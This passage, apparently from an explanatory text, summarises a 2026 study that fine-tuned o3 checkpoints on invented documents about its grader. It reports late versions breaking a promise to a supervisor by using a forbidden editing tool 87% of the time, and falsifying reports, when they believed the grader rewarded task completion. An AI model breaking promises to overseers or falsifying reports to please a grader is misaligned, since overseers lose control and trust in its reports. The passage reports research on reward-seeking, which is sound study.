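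A language model can also form beliefs about how its grader works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such beliefs affect its choices. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. This contrast matters because a model trained only on what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

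Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish a coding task. The results appear in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
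| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the increase was weak or uncertain in some tests. Results changed little for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side.

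The experiment shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader would reward. It does not show that o3's original grader ranked answers wrongly, because the conflict came from the invented documents. When the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want, a model that follows the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the developers, so the two cannot be distinguished by their training rewards. The late version of o3 changed its choice after reading documents about the grader, without receiving any new reward, whereas in the bandit algorithms described earlier only observed rewards change the learner's estimate of which arm is best.
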